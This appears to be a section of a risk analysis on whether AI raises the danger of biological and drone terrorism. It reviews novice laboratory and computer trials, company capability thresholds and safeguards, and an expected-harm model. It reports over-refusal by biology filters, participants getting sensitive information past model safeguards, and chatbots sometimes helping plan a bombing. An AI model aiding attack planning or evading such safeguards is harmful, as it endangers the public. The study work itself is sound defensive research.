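Earlier tests mostly asked the models themselves exam questions. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such answers in a laboratory. The first studies of people in laboratories were too small to settle this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, distinguished gains in practical skill from gains in knowledge but had too few participants for statistically significant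 results.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions on method.

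Of the 153 people, 77 could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
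|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

Everyone had expected AI to double the success rate, but it did not raise it at all. However, there were only nine successes, so the true ratio of success with AI to success without it could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.24 and 2.62. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence that the work was hard for novices, but it does little to show that AI was useless to them.

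The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, the one core task that many people managed, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

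Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think less of AI's help, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Watching someone do a task may teach tacit knowledge better than text does. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected novices to need a mentor for, so some of what experts call tacit knowledge can apparently be learned online.

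The models' mistakes explain part of the poor result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One core task included a design choice that participants could make at a computer. Originally, 56 AI users were recorded as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a design that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent implied by the original records.

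If the models had given correct advice to all 60 people who reached this stage, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the design right were likely to be the more careful ones. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect newer models to give more uplift in a repeat of the trial.

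### Novices at a computer

AI helped far more when the whole task took place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9).

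Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. The comparison favored the novices because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The trial was less well controlled than Active Site's. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, and some participants found questions from two of the public sets online.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the models' best performance. People may become better at using the models, or the models may come to require less skill. Nearly 90 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, although those safeguards dated from mid-2025.

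*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with hands-on work. It also predicts that AI will help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge. Neither trial tested such experts, who already have laboratory skills and may be more dangerous than novices.

Studies of attack planning have also had conflicting results. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which plans for biological attacks were not significantly better when written with AI, and a December 2025 RAND study that found newer models could guide users through the technical work. The two studies used different methods, so better models may not fully explain the change.

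### What the AI companies report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines two levels of dangerous capability in chemistry and biology. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources. In September it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

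Anthropic kept the same verdict when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's safety report, quotes results from an exercise with two harmless scientific scenarios. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. As in the trials, AI quickly produced a lot of analysis, but much less that would work in practice.

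An earlier Anthropic trial in virology found a similar jump in scores. Participants without AI averaged 0.27, while those with the company's Mythos Preview model working as an agent, carrying out several steps on its own, averaged 0.68, according to *Section 2*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's report on the model.

Since 2025, OpenAI has treated some of its products as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It did this for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs, while conceding that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. For its current GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI commissioned a test in which the model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result.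 Two pandemic scientists also tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version without safeguards, and found it weak at inventing them.

These reports are useful, but the companies choose the tests and decide what the scores mean. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher level, but complains that the company has not explained what score would have reached it. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) argues more broadly that such tests do not directly measure real-world risk.

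The companies now release their strongest models with more safeguards than participants in the trials faced. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model, but the public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and only approved organisations get Mythos. OpenAI says its defences against cyberattackers include training models to refuse, screening for abuse with separate software, and later checks that can lead it to disrupt an attacker's activity.

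It is hard to decide which requests an AI model should block. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, from toxic parts of snake venom, and that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept blocking riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology.

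Most mass-casualty attackers use guns, bombs or vehicles, which the two biology levels do not cover, so general refusals matter more in those cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests for help planning a violent attack more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is only with an earlier model, and federal investigators had already shown in 2026 that leading chatbots would sometimes help plan a bombing.

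### From laboratories to drones

For drones, the trials mainly show that getting advice is different from carrying it out. Someone who wants to arm a drone still has to obtain materials and make something that works, and a chatbot's answers do neither for him. The laboratory trial suggests that a model could pass an exam on explosives without making its user a competent bomb-maker. The trial is less reassuring about easier tasks. AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, which over half of the internet group managed without it, so AI may help most when a novice is already close to succeeding.

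The numbers from these trials do not apply to drones, because making a virus takes weeks of delicate work, whereas manufacturers design consumer drones for beginners. The trials also tested AI as an adviser, while the most important software on a drone does part of the pilot's job.

The software Ukrainian units use to coordinate groups of drones is an example, though Kempkey and colleagues cite a Royal United Services Institute researcher who noted that it still cannot make hundreds of drones move together on their own. Other systems help a drone navigate or stay aimed at a target that a person has picked.

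| Barrier | Effect of software that steers or aims |
|---|---|
| Pilot skill | Lowers it, and may let one person direct several drones |
| Payload | Leaves it, since each drone lifts no more than before |
| Explosives and other materials | Leaves it |
| Willingness to kill | Leaves it |
| Detection before the attack | Mostly leaves it, though a plotter may need fewer helpers |

Pilot skill does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In Mexico, cartel drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Human piloting skill spread there without any help from AI. Islamic State's pilots at Mosul could already drop bombs close to their targets, and better aim would not have made the bombs larger. In the Tennessee case, Philippi had a drone but depended on the FBI for explosives.

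Steering software could still make attacks deadlier if it let one attacker do what now takes a trained team, because many small payloads can add up to a large one. But a lone attacker would need to buy or make all those payloads, which costs more and gives other people more chances to notice. Larger drones supplied from abroad seem a more direct route to high death tolls, as Sudan's war has shown.

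### A model of the change

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by Kempkey and colleagues, is the fullest recent attempt to apply the expected-harm formula to AI. It mainly examines whether wars between great powers are a much larger source of catastrophic risk than other conflicts. It also examines whether these other conflicts add to the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and considers three ways that harm could grow as AI improves: fighters and operatives may bring skills home from war zones, AI may help people plan attacks, and AI may help groups work together.

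For each, Kempkey and colleagues judge how likely attempts, success and severity are to rise. They use the British intelligence services' scale, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90.

| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely, now and later | Likely now, highly likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
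| AI help with planning | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Realistic possibility now, likely later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, realistic possibility later | Low |

"Later" means whenever AI systems become more capable and attackers can get hold of them. If that happens slowly, the effects will also come slowly.

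The ratings leave out how much a term might rise, so multiplying them can't give a forecast of deaths. For example, an unlikely tenfold increase would matter more than a highly likely increase of 2 per cent.

Their confidence is lowest about coordination because nobody has yet seen AI bring together groups that could not have cooperated before. Their evidence on war-zone skills is better, but it measures how often fighters pass on such skills more than how much harm results. One study they cite found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home to join a plot, though plots with a returned fighter were more likely to kill. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group HTS, but according to the same reports, this played only a modest part in the group's success.

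The judgement on planning fits the trials well, because AI improved written answers much more than laboratory work. That is a reason to expect better plans sooner than deadlier attacks. Kempkey and colleagues add that AI agents have begun to operate laboratory robots, which could narrow that gap. They also warn that severity could rise more than they estimate if the recent findings on biology hold up.

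### Working the formula

Invented numbers can illustrate what these judgements would mean. Suppose that people in some country attempt 10 attacks a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success kills five people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.10 × 5, or five a year. Now suppose AI raises one or more of these terms by 40 per cent, the size of the pooled effect in the laboratory trial, though the trial measured none of them directly.

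| Invented case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10% | 5 | 5.0 |
| Success rises by 40% | 10 | 14% | 5 | 7.0 |
| Attempts and success rise by 40% | 14 | 14% | 5 | 9.8 |
| All three rise by 40% | 14 | 14% | 7 | 13.7 |
| All three double | 20 | 20% | 10 | 40.0 |
| Attempts rise by 40%, success falls by 30% | 14 | 7% | 5 | 4.9 |

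A moderate rise in all three terms nearly triples the expected deaths, and doubling each multiplies them by eight. Modest uplift can therefore have a large effect if it raises all three at once. The last row shows that harm might not rise at all if AI brought in more plotters but they were careless or left chat logs that police could use.

### Whether past rarity is misleading

The best argument against relying on the historical record is that AI may remove the barrier that kept attacks rare. Terrorists have gone decades without a successful biological mass killing, but if the main reason was a lack of skill, and AI can now supply that skill, the past rate is a poor guide. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) similarly argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard, because some misuse would need only basic skills.

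An attacker must be willing to kill, and must also have a workable plan, obtain materials, make the weapon work and avoid arrest. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades, but Kempkey and colleagues note that the manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks, because carrying out the plan was still hard.

Some arithmetic shows where each side is right. Let s be the share of willing attackers with enough skill, m the share of those who can get the materials, and d the share of those who escape detection. The success rate is then:

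**success rate = s × m × d**

If AI gave everyone the skill, s would rise to 1 and the success rate would be multiplied by 1/s, whatever the values of m and d. Removing one barrier could therefore greatly increase the danger, but the remaining barriers would still limit the success rate to m × d.

The laboratory trial gives a rough value of s for biology. Five of 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks, so an AI that enabled everyone to complete them would make success at that stage about 15 times as common. If, for illustration, one in ten people could get the materials and three in ten of those escaped detection, the overall success rate would rise from about one in 500 to one in 33. That rise would make the historical record badly misleading, even though nearly all attempts would still fail.

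The argument that AI removes the critical barrier is much weaker for small drones than for biology, because the possible gain from better piloting is much smaller. If half of would-be attackers could already fly well enough, perfect steering software would at most double their success rate. The gain might be smaller still, because anyone who lacks only piloting skill can use a truck or a rifle instead.

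So far, Active Site's trial supports the reply, since AI did not raise the share of novices who finished. About 95 per cent of them failed even though they had conditions that no terrorist has, including a stocked laboratory, pay and no fear of arrest. But the trial tested one generation of models for only eight weeks, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for five years. Zhang and colleagues' results and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues favour the opposing argument, because AI already helped greatly with knowledge and its errors in the laboratory task are disappearing.

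The reply depends mostly on barriers that no trial has measured. Active Site supplied the materials, and nobody in any of these studies was hiding from the police. Forecasts are the best available substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, after the laboratory trial, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. They evidently expected other barriers to offset much of the gain. However, outbreaks caused by people include accidents, and similar forecasters had greatly overestimated how well AI would do in the laboratory trial.
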